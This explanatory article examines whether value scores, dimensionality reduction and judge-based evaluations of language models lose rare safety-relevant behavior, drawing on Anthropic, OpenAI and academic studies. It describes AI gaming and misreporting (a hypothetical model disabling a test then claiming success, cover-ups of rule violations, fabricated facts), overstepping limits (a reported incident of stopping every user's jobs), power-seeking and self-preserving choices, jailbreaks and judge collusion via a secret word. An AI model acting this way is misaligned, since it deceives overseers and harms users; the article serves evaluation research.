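# Does Compressing AI Behavior into a Few Value Dimensions Hide Safety-Relevant Signal?

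## From transcripts to value scores

A value score is a number that describes how strongly a language model expresses a value or trait, such as warmth or caution, in its responses. Evaluators usually compute several scores together. The few dimensions they choose make up a value space, and the scores give each model or single response a position in it. Developers use these positions to compare one version of a model with the next.

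Researchers compress the data because there is too much of it to work with directly. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found more than 3,000 distinct values in 700,000 conversations. Its *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) reduces them to four axes that capture 15% of the variation. This compression is lossy, meaning that nobody can fully recover the original data from the shorter description. Much of what it drops may be noise or incidental variety, but it could also drop a rare and dangerous act, and someone who sees only the scores could not detect it.

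### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluator who wants to describe a new assistant model by its warmth, caution and deference to the user must first choose prompts, and that choice determines which behaviors the results can describe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) approximates ordinary use. It takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is instead designed to find problematic behavior. Researchers write short descriptions of scenarios to test, and a second model, the auditor, simulates the user and the tools in a conversation with the model under test.

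This step produces transcripts, each the full record of one interaction: the user's messages, the model's replies and, where the model works as an agent, the commands it ran and their results. Our evaluator collects 10,000 of them. People cannot read that many carefully, so evaluators use software for most of the reading. *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes sampling many transcripts and inspecting them with automated tools as the typical way to evaluate a language model's behavior.

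Next, a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' responses, reads and labels each transcript. The label can be a yes or no, a grade on a scale, or a preference between two responses. Judges make mistakes, but we assume for now that this one is accurate. It grades each of the 10,000 transcripts separately for warmth, caution and deference, producing 30,000 numbers.

The evaluator then averages the labels for each model, as in Anthropic's first published Petri results, which were mean scores on behaviors such as deception toward the user and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An evaluator with three labels could stop here, but with hundreds, the usual next step is to fit a few dimensions that reproduce most of the pattern in the labels and report where the model sits on them. Some pipelines fit the dimensions first and average afterwards. Others never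 label single responses. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), for example, has models compare one another's answers and fits the dimensions to those comparisons. The procedure is not settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, ran until March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

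The evaluator ends up with three numbers for the model, which might show that it is a little warmer than average, slightly less cautious, and about as deferential. When Anthropic released Petri, it called distilling behavior into metrics "inherently reductive" and said it got the most from the tool by tracking the numbers and also reading the transcripts closely. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

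### Ten transcripts in ten thousand

In this example, the model also sabotages its task in 10 of the 10,000 transcripts. A user asks it to fix a program, and it quietly disables the test that would have exposed a faulty fix, then reports success. The share of transcripts in which a behavior occurs is its base rate, so sabotage here has a base rate of 0.001. It matters a lot whether these ten transcripts are also unusual in warmth, caution or deference.

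A rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for milder misbehavior. Williams and colleagues ran automated graders over real ChatGPT traffic and found that GPT-5.4 presented something as fact, contrary to what its own reasoning indicated, in about 322 of every 100,000 replies. Disallowed sexual content appeared in about 110, and praise or help for extremist causes in fewer than 5. Severe acts by agents seem to be far rarer. In the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported clear cases of the model covering up its rule violations in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All of them came from versions earlier than the final one. Anthropic added that the rate could be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option. The running example of sabotage at 1 in 1,000 is therefore,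 if anything, an easy case, since a summary that loses it will probably do no better at one in a million.

Evaluators look for more than sabotage. Petri's first scenarios covered behaviors including deception, self-preservation, power-seeking, cooperating with harmful requests and encouraging a user's delusions. The Mythos Preview assessment also covered hidden goals, attempts to hide dangerous capabilities, and willingness to undermine safeguards. From here on, "safety-relevant signal" means anything in the transcripts that should change an evaluator's estimate of whether, how often or in what circumstances a model behaves in such ways.

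Under this definition, value scores can still carry safety-relevant signal. For example, if very deferential models help with harmful requests more often, a deference score carries such signal, and an evaluator can use it without having seen a harmful request. Anthropic's study of Claude's values suggests that future work look for correlations between value profiles and problematic behavior.

### Average-case and worst-case questions

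A good description of how a model usually behaves can be a poor description of the worst it might do and how likely that is, and the reverse is also true. For example, two models can have identical averages on warmth, caution and deference even though only one of them ever sabotages anything.

Chang and colleagues explicitly distinguish average-case alignment, which their scores summarize, from the rare catastrophic failures, deliberate attacks and scheming that a large body of safety research studies. They consider both worth studying but think the average case is comparatively neglected. They focus on it mainly because, when many AI agents interact, the outcome depends on how each one ordinarily behaves. This is a sensible reason to use averages when evaluating such interactions.

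The case for the other question rests on scale and severity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs are in many cases rare for a supposedly safe model, yet frequent enough to occur once the model is widely used. At a million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about daily. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that developers typically train systems for average-case performance, which can fail to control the probability of harmful events in the tail, the rare and extreme end of a system's behavior. The problem can also arise without a malicious model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that run far too long or repeat themselves. Both failures are rare under ordinary prompts, do not show up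 in average-case evaluation, and are disproportionately expensive when they occur.

The two answers diverged widely for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged it "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior", and on every assessment that isolated the model's propensities, all the versions in use looked less risky than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the company also counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's automated audits during training had not made clear how severe such incidents could be, because they did not reproduce long sessions on networked computers well. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater capability and new kinds of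 use, not to worse dispositions. That explanation is plausible, but it does not solve the evaluator's problem, because the incidents came as a surprise even though the favorable averages were accurate.

### Spread, surprise and shared information

To say exactly what a summary loses takes five measures. The running example supplies a number for each.

**Variance** measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. A yes/no label coded 1 and 0, with base rate *p*, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). An evenly split label therefore has a variance of 0.25, while the sabotage flag has a variance of 0.000999, about 250 times smaller. Any method that ranks features of the data by variance will put sabotage near the bottom unless someone intervenes.

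**Principal component analysis** is one such method, commonly used to reduce many labels to a few dimensions. It first finds the direction along which the transcripts vary most. A direction here is a weighted mix of the labels. Each later direction is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The evaluator keeps only the first few directions. Suppose warmth and deference each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The total variance is 2 and the variance along the first direction is 1.6, so one number per transcript preserves 80% of the variance in the two labels.

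How well this works on real data varies widely. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applied it to the scores that seven language models gave to the same texts. For sentiment, one component explained 85% of the variance, but across all the qualities measured, it took an average of five components out of seven to reach 90%. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the method to models' internal activity while they played several hundred characters, and needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance.

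The scale of the scores also matters. *Same Text, Different Numbers* standardized its scores first so that a rater who used a wider range would not dominate the result. Standardizing the sabotage flag would raise its variance from 0.000999 to 1, the same as warmth's, but the benefit is limited. In a table of several hundred labels, the leading components capture large groups of correlated labels, and a flag correlated with none of them still contributes only one unit of variance among hundreds.

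**Entropy** measures uncertainty in place of spread. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, build it up from the information in a single outcome, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits for an outcome of probability *p*: the rarer the outcome, the more one learns from seeing it. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a yes/no label,

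H = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

An evenly split label has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. For the sabotage flag, a "yes" carries almost 10 bits but occurs only once in 1,000 transcripts, so it contributes 0.0100 bits to the average. A "no" occurs in nearly every transcript but carries almost no information, so it contributes 0.0014 bits. The total is about 0.0114 bits, about one ninetieth of the even label's entropy. Pinkard and Waller explain that as an outcome becomes rarer, its probability shrinks much faster than its information grows, so its contribution to entropy goes to zero. The formula does not account for how much harm the outcome does.

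**Held-out log-loss** measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. A forecaster gives each possible outcome a probability, and the loss is log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability given to what actually happened, averaged over all cases. "Held-out" means that the loss is computed on transcripts not used for fitting, so a method can't improve its score by memorizing its data. Someone who forecasts sabotage at 0.001 for every transcript has a loss of 0.0114 bits, which is again the entropy, and no constant forecast can do better. Someone who forecasts 0.0001, ten times too low, has a loss of 0.0134 bits. Over 10,000 transcripts, this small difference adds up to about 20 bits, or odds of roughly a million to one in favor of the better forecast.

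Williams and colleagues encountered this property of log-loss when they scored their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against a naive baseline, the previous model's rates. Their forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.5 for fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for fabricated facts fell further behind the baseline despite its smaller error, largely because fabricated facts were about nine times as common. For most of their analysis, the team preferred to report errors as ratios because they thought large multiplicative errors are what matter in practice.

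**Mutual information** is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once you know the first. Suppose that all ten sabotage transcripts fall in the less cautious half of the 10,000. The sabotage rate is then 0.002 in that half, double the overall rate, and zero in the other. The remaining entropy averages 0.0104 bits, so the caution score, used in this coarse way, provides 0.0010 bits of information about sabotage. This is useful to an evaluator because it halves the reading, but it is only about 9% of the 0.0114 bits there were to learn.

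The other 91% is still in the transcripts, because anyone who read them in full could see which ones contain sabotage. Write *T* for the transcript, *V* for its value scores and *D* for the dangerous behavior. Since the scores come from the transcript, the information that *T* carries about *D* splits into what *V* already provides and what *T* adds for someone who knows *V*. The second part is the conditional mutual information, I(*D*; *T* | *V*). The compression hides safety-relevant signal exactly when this second part is greater than zero, however much other information it discards. The same definitions apply to a whole model, with *T* as the full set of transcripts, *V* as the model's reported position and *D* as what the model goes on to do in use.

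## How value spaces are built

Whether the scores miss safety-relevant information in the transcripts depends on how researchers made the scores. Much of that work happens before anyone computes a dimension, when researchers decide which conversations to include and which words may describe them. Later steps can't recover a behavior that these decisions leave out. Anthropic's four axes and EigenBench differ greatly in these decisions, and both teams documented theirs well enough for an outsider to trace most of what was left out.

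### A vocabulary of 3,307 values

The four axes start from a list of value terms that Anthropic researchers had compiled a year earlier. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues sampled 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from February 18 to 25, 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They defined a value loosely, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If a user complains about a role at work that doesn't suit them and Claude suggests treating it as a chance to build new skills, that counts as valuing "professional growth", even if Claude never uses the phrase.

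The team first filtered the conversations by having a small Claude model rate, on a four-level scale, how much subjective judgment each request required. They kept only the top two levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. This is sensible because a question about the chemical formula for photosynthesis gives a model little room to express values. But the filter's instructions list "Debug this function" as an example of the second-lowest level, which the team discarded, and the sabotage in the running example happens during a task of this kind. Because the filter rates what the task requires, it would probably have removed all ten of those transcripts, however the model had behaved.

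Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and wrote a label of one to four words for every value it found, about four per conversation. A privacy step dropped labels found in only one or a few conversations, leaving 3,307 distinct values. Reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations and agreed with them 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence for the common labels but almost no evidence about the rare ones, because a value that occurs in 0.01% of conversations has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 80.

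The team next arranged the values in a hierarchy. Software converted the name of each value into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped names with similar numbers. A language model named the groups. The researchers reviewed every group and rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate. Repeating the procedure reduced the 3,307 values to 266 groups, then 26, then 5.

| Top-level category | Share of all value expressions | What it covers |
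|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigor, logic, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

The values within these categories vary widely in frequency. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

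Some of the rare values were relevant to safety. Huang and colleagues found "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality" among them, all below 0.16% and most around 0.01%. These values often clustered around specific tasks, which helped the team identify possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and pass them to Anthropic's safety teams. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700000 Claude conversations*, the researchers believed users had deliberately bypassed Claude's guardrails in these cases.

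Someone reading only the five top-level shares would not have noticed these cases. If 0.01% is a share of conversations, a typical value of this kind appeared in about 31 of the 308,210, in a sample that produced about 1.2 million labels. If it became ten times as common, the share of its top-level category would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points, which a table with one decimal place would usually not show. The category names would not help either, since all five describe things a developer would want. Assuming that at least some of the flagged cases were real jailbreaks, this is a documented instance of I(*D*; *T* | *V*) being greater than zero, with the five shares as *V*. The team could find the cases because it had kept the lower levels of the hierarchy and looked at them.

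### From 339 labels to four axes

For the 2026 study, Anthropic researchers sorted the 3,307 terms by hand into 339 groups of similar meaning. They then drew a new sample of 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample has equal shares from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or roughly 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations. This design is good for comparing models and languages, but the overall averages do not describe ordinary traffic, where the languages are not equally common.

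Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, producing about 105 million yes/no labels. The tool also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Anthropic then controlled for the task, topic and user values, to measure Claude's behavior separately from what people were asking for. A common way to do this is to predict each label from those three things and keep only the difference between the prediction and the actual label. For instance, if nearly every reply to a grieving user is warm, a warm reply in that setting differs little from the prediction, while a cold one differs a lot.

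The team then used dimensionality reduction to find values that tend to occur together. Responses labeled "warm" are often also labeled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate", so a single axis can run from warmth to rigor. Values fall on the same side of an axis because they appear in the same conversations, whereas the 2025 hierarchy grouped values whose names had similar meanings. A conversation's position on an axis depends on which side's values Claude expressed more.

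| Axis | Values with much weight at the first end | Values with much weight at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible communication, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, positivity, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
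| Candor vs. Execution | Intellectual honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, order |

Each axis depends mainly on a small set of values. On any given axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average.

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of what remained after the controls, so the axes leave out the other 85% as well as everything the controls had removed. But if all 339 labels had the same variance and none were correlated, any four axes of this kind would capture only 4/339 of the variation, or 1.2%. These axes capture much more than that, so they reflect real patterns in how Claude's values occur together.

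The axes mostly reflect patterns among common values. At the frequencies in the 2025 study, the variance of "helpfulness" is about 1,800 times that of a value found in 0.01% of conversations, so without rescaling, the rare value has almost no influence on the direction of the axes.

Placing two values at opposite ends of one axis also loses information. The Decoder reports that conversations high in deference were usually low in caution, and that warmth and rigor traded off in the same way. Depth and brevity, however, could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. A conversation with plenty of both values can therefore land near the middle of the axis, in the same place as one with neither.

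### Differences between models and languages

To compare models, Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations on each axis and expressed the result in standard deviations (σ) from the overall mean. Opus 4.7 sits 0.24σ toward caution and 0.23σ toward depth. It more often warned users of risks without being asked and pushed back on false assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.17σ toward warmth and 0.14σ toward both deference and brevity, and was more inclined to affirm users' ideas and to joke. Opus 4.6 leans toward rigor, deference and brevity by 0.10σ or less, and tended to get straight to the point.

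These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the first axis, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.38σ. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. But the averages are precise, with a random error of about 0.003σ, because each model contributes about 103,000 conversations.

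The values Claude expressed varied most between languages on the Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution axes. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It leaned furthest toward candor in Dutch and toward execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic does not yet know what in the training data causes these differences, or how many of them are desirable.

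Anthropic points out that these profiles match the impressions of its staff and of users, who had noticed, for example, that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. The Decoder objects that the results largely match profiles Anthropic had already described, so the agreement is not an independent check. It also notes that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a Claude model was grading Claude models, including itself. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages. These criticisms are fair, but they concern the accuracy of the scores, and an evaluator would still be left with four numbers even if the labels were perfectly accurate.

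Anthropic suggests running this kind of profile before and after a model's release to flag unexpected shifts in its values. With samples this large, it should work well for broad shifts in tone or caution. It would be much worse at detecting something like the running example. If a model sabotaged its task in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and each of those conversations scored 3σ from the average in the same direction on an axis, the model's average would move by 0.003σ, about the size of the random error.

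### What the four axes never received

Several kinds of information had already gone before Anthropic fitted any axis:

- All use outside Claude.ai. This excludes transcripts from Claude Code, for example.
- All conversations in which the task was not subjective.
- The text itself. A yes/no label does not record how strongly Claude expressed a value, at what point in the conversation, or what happened as a result. Claude did write a short description with each label, which Anthropic used to illustrate the differences between models.
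- Distinctions between terms in the same group, which contains about ten of the original 3,307 on average.
- Any value with no counterpart in the 2025 list, which came from Claude 3 and 3.5 models. If newer models express something that those models never did, no column exists for it.
- Whatever the task, the topic and the user's own values could predict.

The last of these is easy to overlook because controlling for context is normally good practice, and it is the right choice for comparing the characters of two models. But it can be counterproductive for finding dangerous behavior, because the circumstances are often the main clue. The troubling values in the 2025 study often clustered around specific tasks, and controlling for task removes the part of a pattern that the task predicts. If all three models misbehave equally often in response to one kind of request, the control removes most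 of that regularity before the axes are built. Some of the difference between models remains if only one of them misbehaves.

### EigenBench and its judges

Chang and colleagues built their value space by having models decide which of two responses better fits a list of written criteria, which they call a constitution. They did not label any values in the responses. Their constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which is to prefer the response that considers the impact on everyone who might be affected. They also wrote constitutions for conservatism and deep ecology, and the method can be used with any constitution.

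For each comparison, two models answer the same prompt, usually a question from the online forum r/AskReddit. Neither is told the criteria or that its answer will be judged. A third model acts as the judge and is not told which models wrote the answers. It comments on each answer separately, then picks a winner or declares a tie. The judge also sees the two answers in the opposite order, and if it reverses its preference, the team records a tie. In one test without the separate comments, GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs. The comments reduced this to 24%, but across the five judges tested, about 20% of the data remained inconsistent.

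The team then fits a statistical model to the outcomes. The classic Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a single number for its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends on their two strengths. Davidson extended it to allow ties in 1970. Chang and colleagues replace the single number with vectors, so that judges can disagree about what the criteria mean. Each model *j* has a disposition vⱼ, whose *d* coordinates describe *d* latent aspects of the constitution. Each judge *i* has a lens uᵢ, whose coordinates describe how much weight that judge gives to each aspect. Each judge also has a tie propensity λᵢ. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

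- *i* prefers *j* to *k*: exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / Z
- *i* prefers *k* to *j*: exp(uᵢ·vₖ) / Z
- *i* declares a tie: λᵢ exp(½ uᵢ·(vⱼ + vₖ)) / Z

Here, uᵢ·vⱼ means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the lenses, dispositions and tie propensities that make the recorded outcomes most likely.

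In a two-dimensional space, suppose model *j* is at (1, 0) and model *k* is at (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0) gives weight only to the first dimension. If its tie propensity is 1, it prefers *j* about 51% of the time and *k* about 19%, and otherwise declares a tie. A judge with the lens (0, 1) has the opposite preferences. With only one dimension, such as kindness, judges could differ in how strongly they favored the kinder model, but they would all favor the same one unless a judge's weight were negative.

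In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures as judges and fitted a two-dimensional space for kindness. The judges ranged from secular figures such as Feynman and Lenin at one end to Pope Francis at the other, so the space partly captured how the judges understood kindness.

The published score compresses this further. From the fitted vectors, the team computes how much each judge trusts each model, Tᵢⱼ, and then solves

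tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

for the consensus scores *t*. A judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself scores well. This rests on the premise that models that fit the constitution better are also better at judging fit. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness, but they are less sure about a trait such as being plainspoken. A final formula converts each score to an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. However many dimensions the fit used, the leaderboard shows one number per model.

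Two checks give reasonable evidence that the numbers are meaningful. Seven human judges differed from the models about as much as they differed from one another. The method also ranked 15 models on graduate-level science questions, without being given the answers, and its order was nearly right, 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the true ranking.

A score also depends heavily on the prompt. In a test that combined five language models with five personas, the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%. Collusion can raise scores too. As the team added more copies of a persona instructed to use a secret word and favor any answer containing it, the copies' scores rose rapidly.

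### Three kinds of averaging

Chang and colleagues list three averages that make an EigenBench score a measure of average-case alignment. The score averages uniformly over the scenarios and over the criteria in the constitution. It also averages over the judging models, with each judge weighted by its own score.

For rare behavior, the average over scenarios matters most. The formula has no term for the scenario, so it treats all of a judge's comparisons between two models as independent draws from the same distribution. If a model gives a terrible answer in 1 scenario out of 1,000 and is otherwise unchanged, the share of comparisons it wins can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A slightly less considerate tone in every answer could easily lower that share more.

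The average over criteria can hide a different kind of failure, because a model that does badly on one of the eight criteria for kindness can make up for it on the other seven. The weighted average over judges can also hide a problem if the only judge to notice it has a low score and therefore little influence.

Information is also lost before the fit. Each comparison reduces two full responses to one of three outcomes. These outcomes are relative, so two equally harmful answers tie just as two equally kind ones do. Reversed preferences are also recorded as ties, so a tie can mean either that the judge was confused or that it considered the answers equally good. Judges look only for what the constitution mentions. The models answer questions in writing, so the data don't show what they would do with access to a computer. These limits restrict what anyone can infer about safety from a good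 score, though they aren't flaws in a tool for comparing how kind models are on average.

### How many dimensions 37 models need

EigenBench can also directly test how much information a small number of dimensions loses. Setting the number of dimensions, *d*, to 1 assumes that all judges interpret the constitution in the same way and differ only in how strong their preferences are. When *d* equals the number of models, each judge can have an independent set of preferences. Chang and colleagues try several values of *d* in each experiment and choose the one with the lowest held-out log-loss.

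For small populations, going from two dimensions to the maximum usually made little difference, so a test of only eight models could reasonably suggest that two dimensions were enough. The team then ran the kindness constitution on 37 models from many developers, with 140,000 comparisons over 2,000 scenarios. With this larger population, the held-out loss kept falling until about 30 dimensions and then leveled off, with no sign of overfitting.

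Thirty dimensions is close to the most that 37 models could need, since 37 dimensions can reproduce any pattern of preferences the formula allows. The best description of this population was therefore hardly compressed. Adding dimensions reduced the loss on comparisons that were not used in the fit, so the additional dimensions must contain real structure. This suggests that a value space needs more dimensions when its models are more varied. A two-dimensional space that works for one company's models might fail once an unusual model is added, which is when an evaluator would most want it to work.

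The result does not measure hidden danger, because the extra dimensions describe how models and judges differ over kindness, and much of that may have no bearing on safety. The dimensions beyond the plateau at 30 could still capture something important. Held-out loss is an average over comparisons, so a behavior that affects very few of them has little effect on the curve.

### UniVaR keeps more dimensions

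Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that small value spaces will probably fail to give a full picture of a model's values. Researchers often give language models surveys designed for people, such as Hofstede's cultural values, with 6 dimensions, or Schwartz's basic values, with 19. The team's alternative, UniVaR, is a neural network that turns a model's answers into a high-dimensional vector whose coordinates nobody chooses or names.

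The team began with 87 values from existing research on human values. Language models wrote about 50 questions for each value, such as whether people should put their own needs or the community's first. After removing irrelevant questions, the team had 4,296, and paraphrasing raised the total to 21,480. The team then translated the questions into 25 languages, had language models answer them, and translated all the answers back into English. This produced about a million question-and-answer pairs for training.

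During training, the network receives two separate samples of answers from the same source, where a source is one language model answering in one language. It learns to give these two samples similar vectors and to give samples from different sources dissimilar ones. This is meant to keep information about the source's values and discard information about wording, grammar and style.

Given a new question and answer, UniVaR's vectors identified which of 127 sources it came from 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose text representation and 0.8% for chance. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for code, accuracy fell below 3%, which suggests that UniVaR did not rely mainly on writing style. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also found that vectors for the same language tended to cluster across different models, and that some languages, such as Chinese, Japanese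 and Korean, were close together. Although they reject low-dimensional value spaces, they had to project the vectors onto a two-dimensional map to show this.

UniVaR avoids committing to a few axes, but it discards a good deal of information. Its questions cover only the 87 values on the list. It translates text into English to remove features of the original language, which also loses any meaning the translation software misses. Its data are also answers to questions about values, which may not match behavior. When Chang and colleagues had eight models rate their own kindness, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but came sixth on EigenBench, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third.

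The training method is also poorly suited to preserving rare behavior, because it rewards the network for keeping what two samples from the same source have in common. In the version that worked best, each sample contains at most five answers, so a behavior that occurs in 1 answer out of 1,000 will appear in both samples in only about 1 pair out of 40,000. The vector for a single strange answer might still preserve some trace of the behavior, but the training would do almost nothing to encourage this.

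## What sampling, judging and averaging lose first

An evaluator can lose a rare behavior before fitting any dimensions. In the running example, ten of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and the judge labels every transcript correctly. In practice, a smaller sample may contain no sabotage, the judge may overlook it, and it may barely change the average of the labels.

### Samples that contain no cases

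If a behavior has base rate *p* and an evaluator draws *n* transcripts at random, the chance that none of them contains the behavior is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1-in-10,000 behavior and 1,000 transcripts, this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Base rate | Chance that 1,000 transcripts contain no case | Chance that 10,000 transcripts contain no case | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
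|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | about 3 million |

An evaluator can use the same formula to work out how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Suppose that 3,000 transcripts contain no sabotage. If the true rate were 0.1%, an evaluator would find zero cases only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The evaluator can't tell from this result whether the rate is 0.05% or zero.

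These figures apply when the transcripts are a random sample of the use the evaluator cares about. An auditor that searches for problem behavior, as Petri does, usually needs fewer transcripts to find a given behavior. But the rate it finds is for the auditor's scenarios, so the evaluator still doesn't know how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly got around this limit by measuring more than whether each query produced a given behavior. When a model gets the same query many times, some fraction of its answers may show the behavior, even if the first answer was a refusal. They call this fraction the query's elicitation probability. A test set in which nothing went wrong can therefore still contain information about how close each query came to producing the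 behavior.

The method extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The team assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*, which extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect. For example, if *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁶ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*. The forecast is then about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000.

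To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer, then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, that share fell to 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The typical error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

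Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries and estimates the extremes from it. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The gap between the methods was much larger when they forecast how common high-risk queries would be from test sets that contained none or almost none. The method that used only the top ten queries was off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the one that used all the queries was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. This is direct evidence that typical behavior can predict extreme behavior very poorly, even when the evaluator measures a single harmful behavior without using value scores.

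The team got similar results when it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The team acknowledges that a model's choices on such questions might not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

The forecasting experiments also went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and did not cover changes in the kind of queries people send. The evaluator has to name the behavior in advance and be able to recognize it. Within these limits, forecasting is a good reason to keep probabilities as well as labels, because an evaluator who stores only "no sabotage" for each transcript has nothing to extrapolate from.

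### Judges that rank correctly but miss severe cases

Even when a sample contains severe failures, a judge might overlook some of them. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organizations that need to compare the safety of several models but have no labeled test set for their language or sector. As in Petri, an auditor model plays the user in a conversation with the target model. A judge model then grades the transcript from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The team treats the scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge and settings as a single instrument, so scores from before and after a change to any of them are not comparable.

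The team had no correct answers to check the scores against, so it tested whether the instrument behaves sensibly. It compared ordinary models with copies modified to remove the tendency to refuse. With the more capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of its modified copy 89% to 100% of the time. The choice of target model also explained more of the variance in scores than the choice of auditor or judge did. Scores became stable with repetition. For ordinary models, on a 100-point scale, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while a nine-run average was only 0.9 points away. These tests are good evidence that the score measures something about the target, but Gautam and colleagues add that they don't show how safe a model would be in a particular job.

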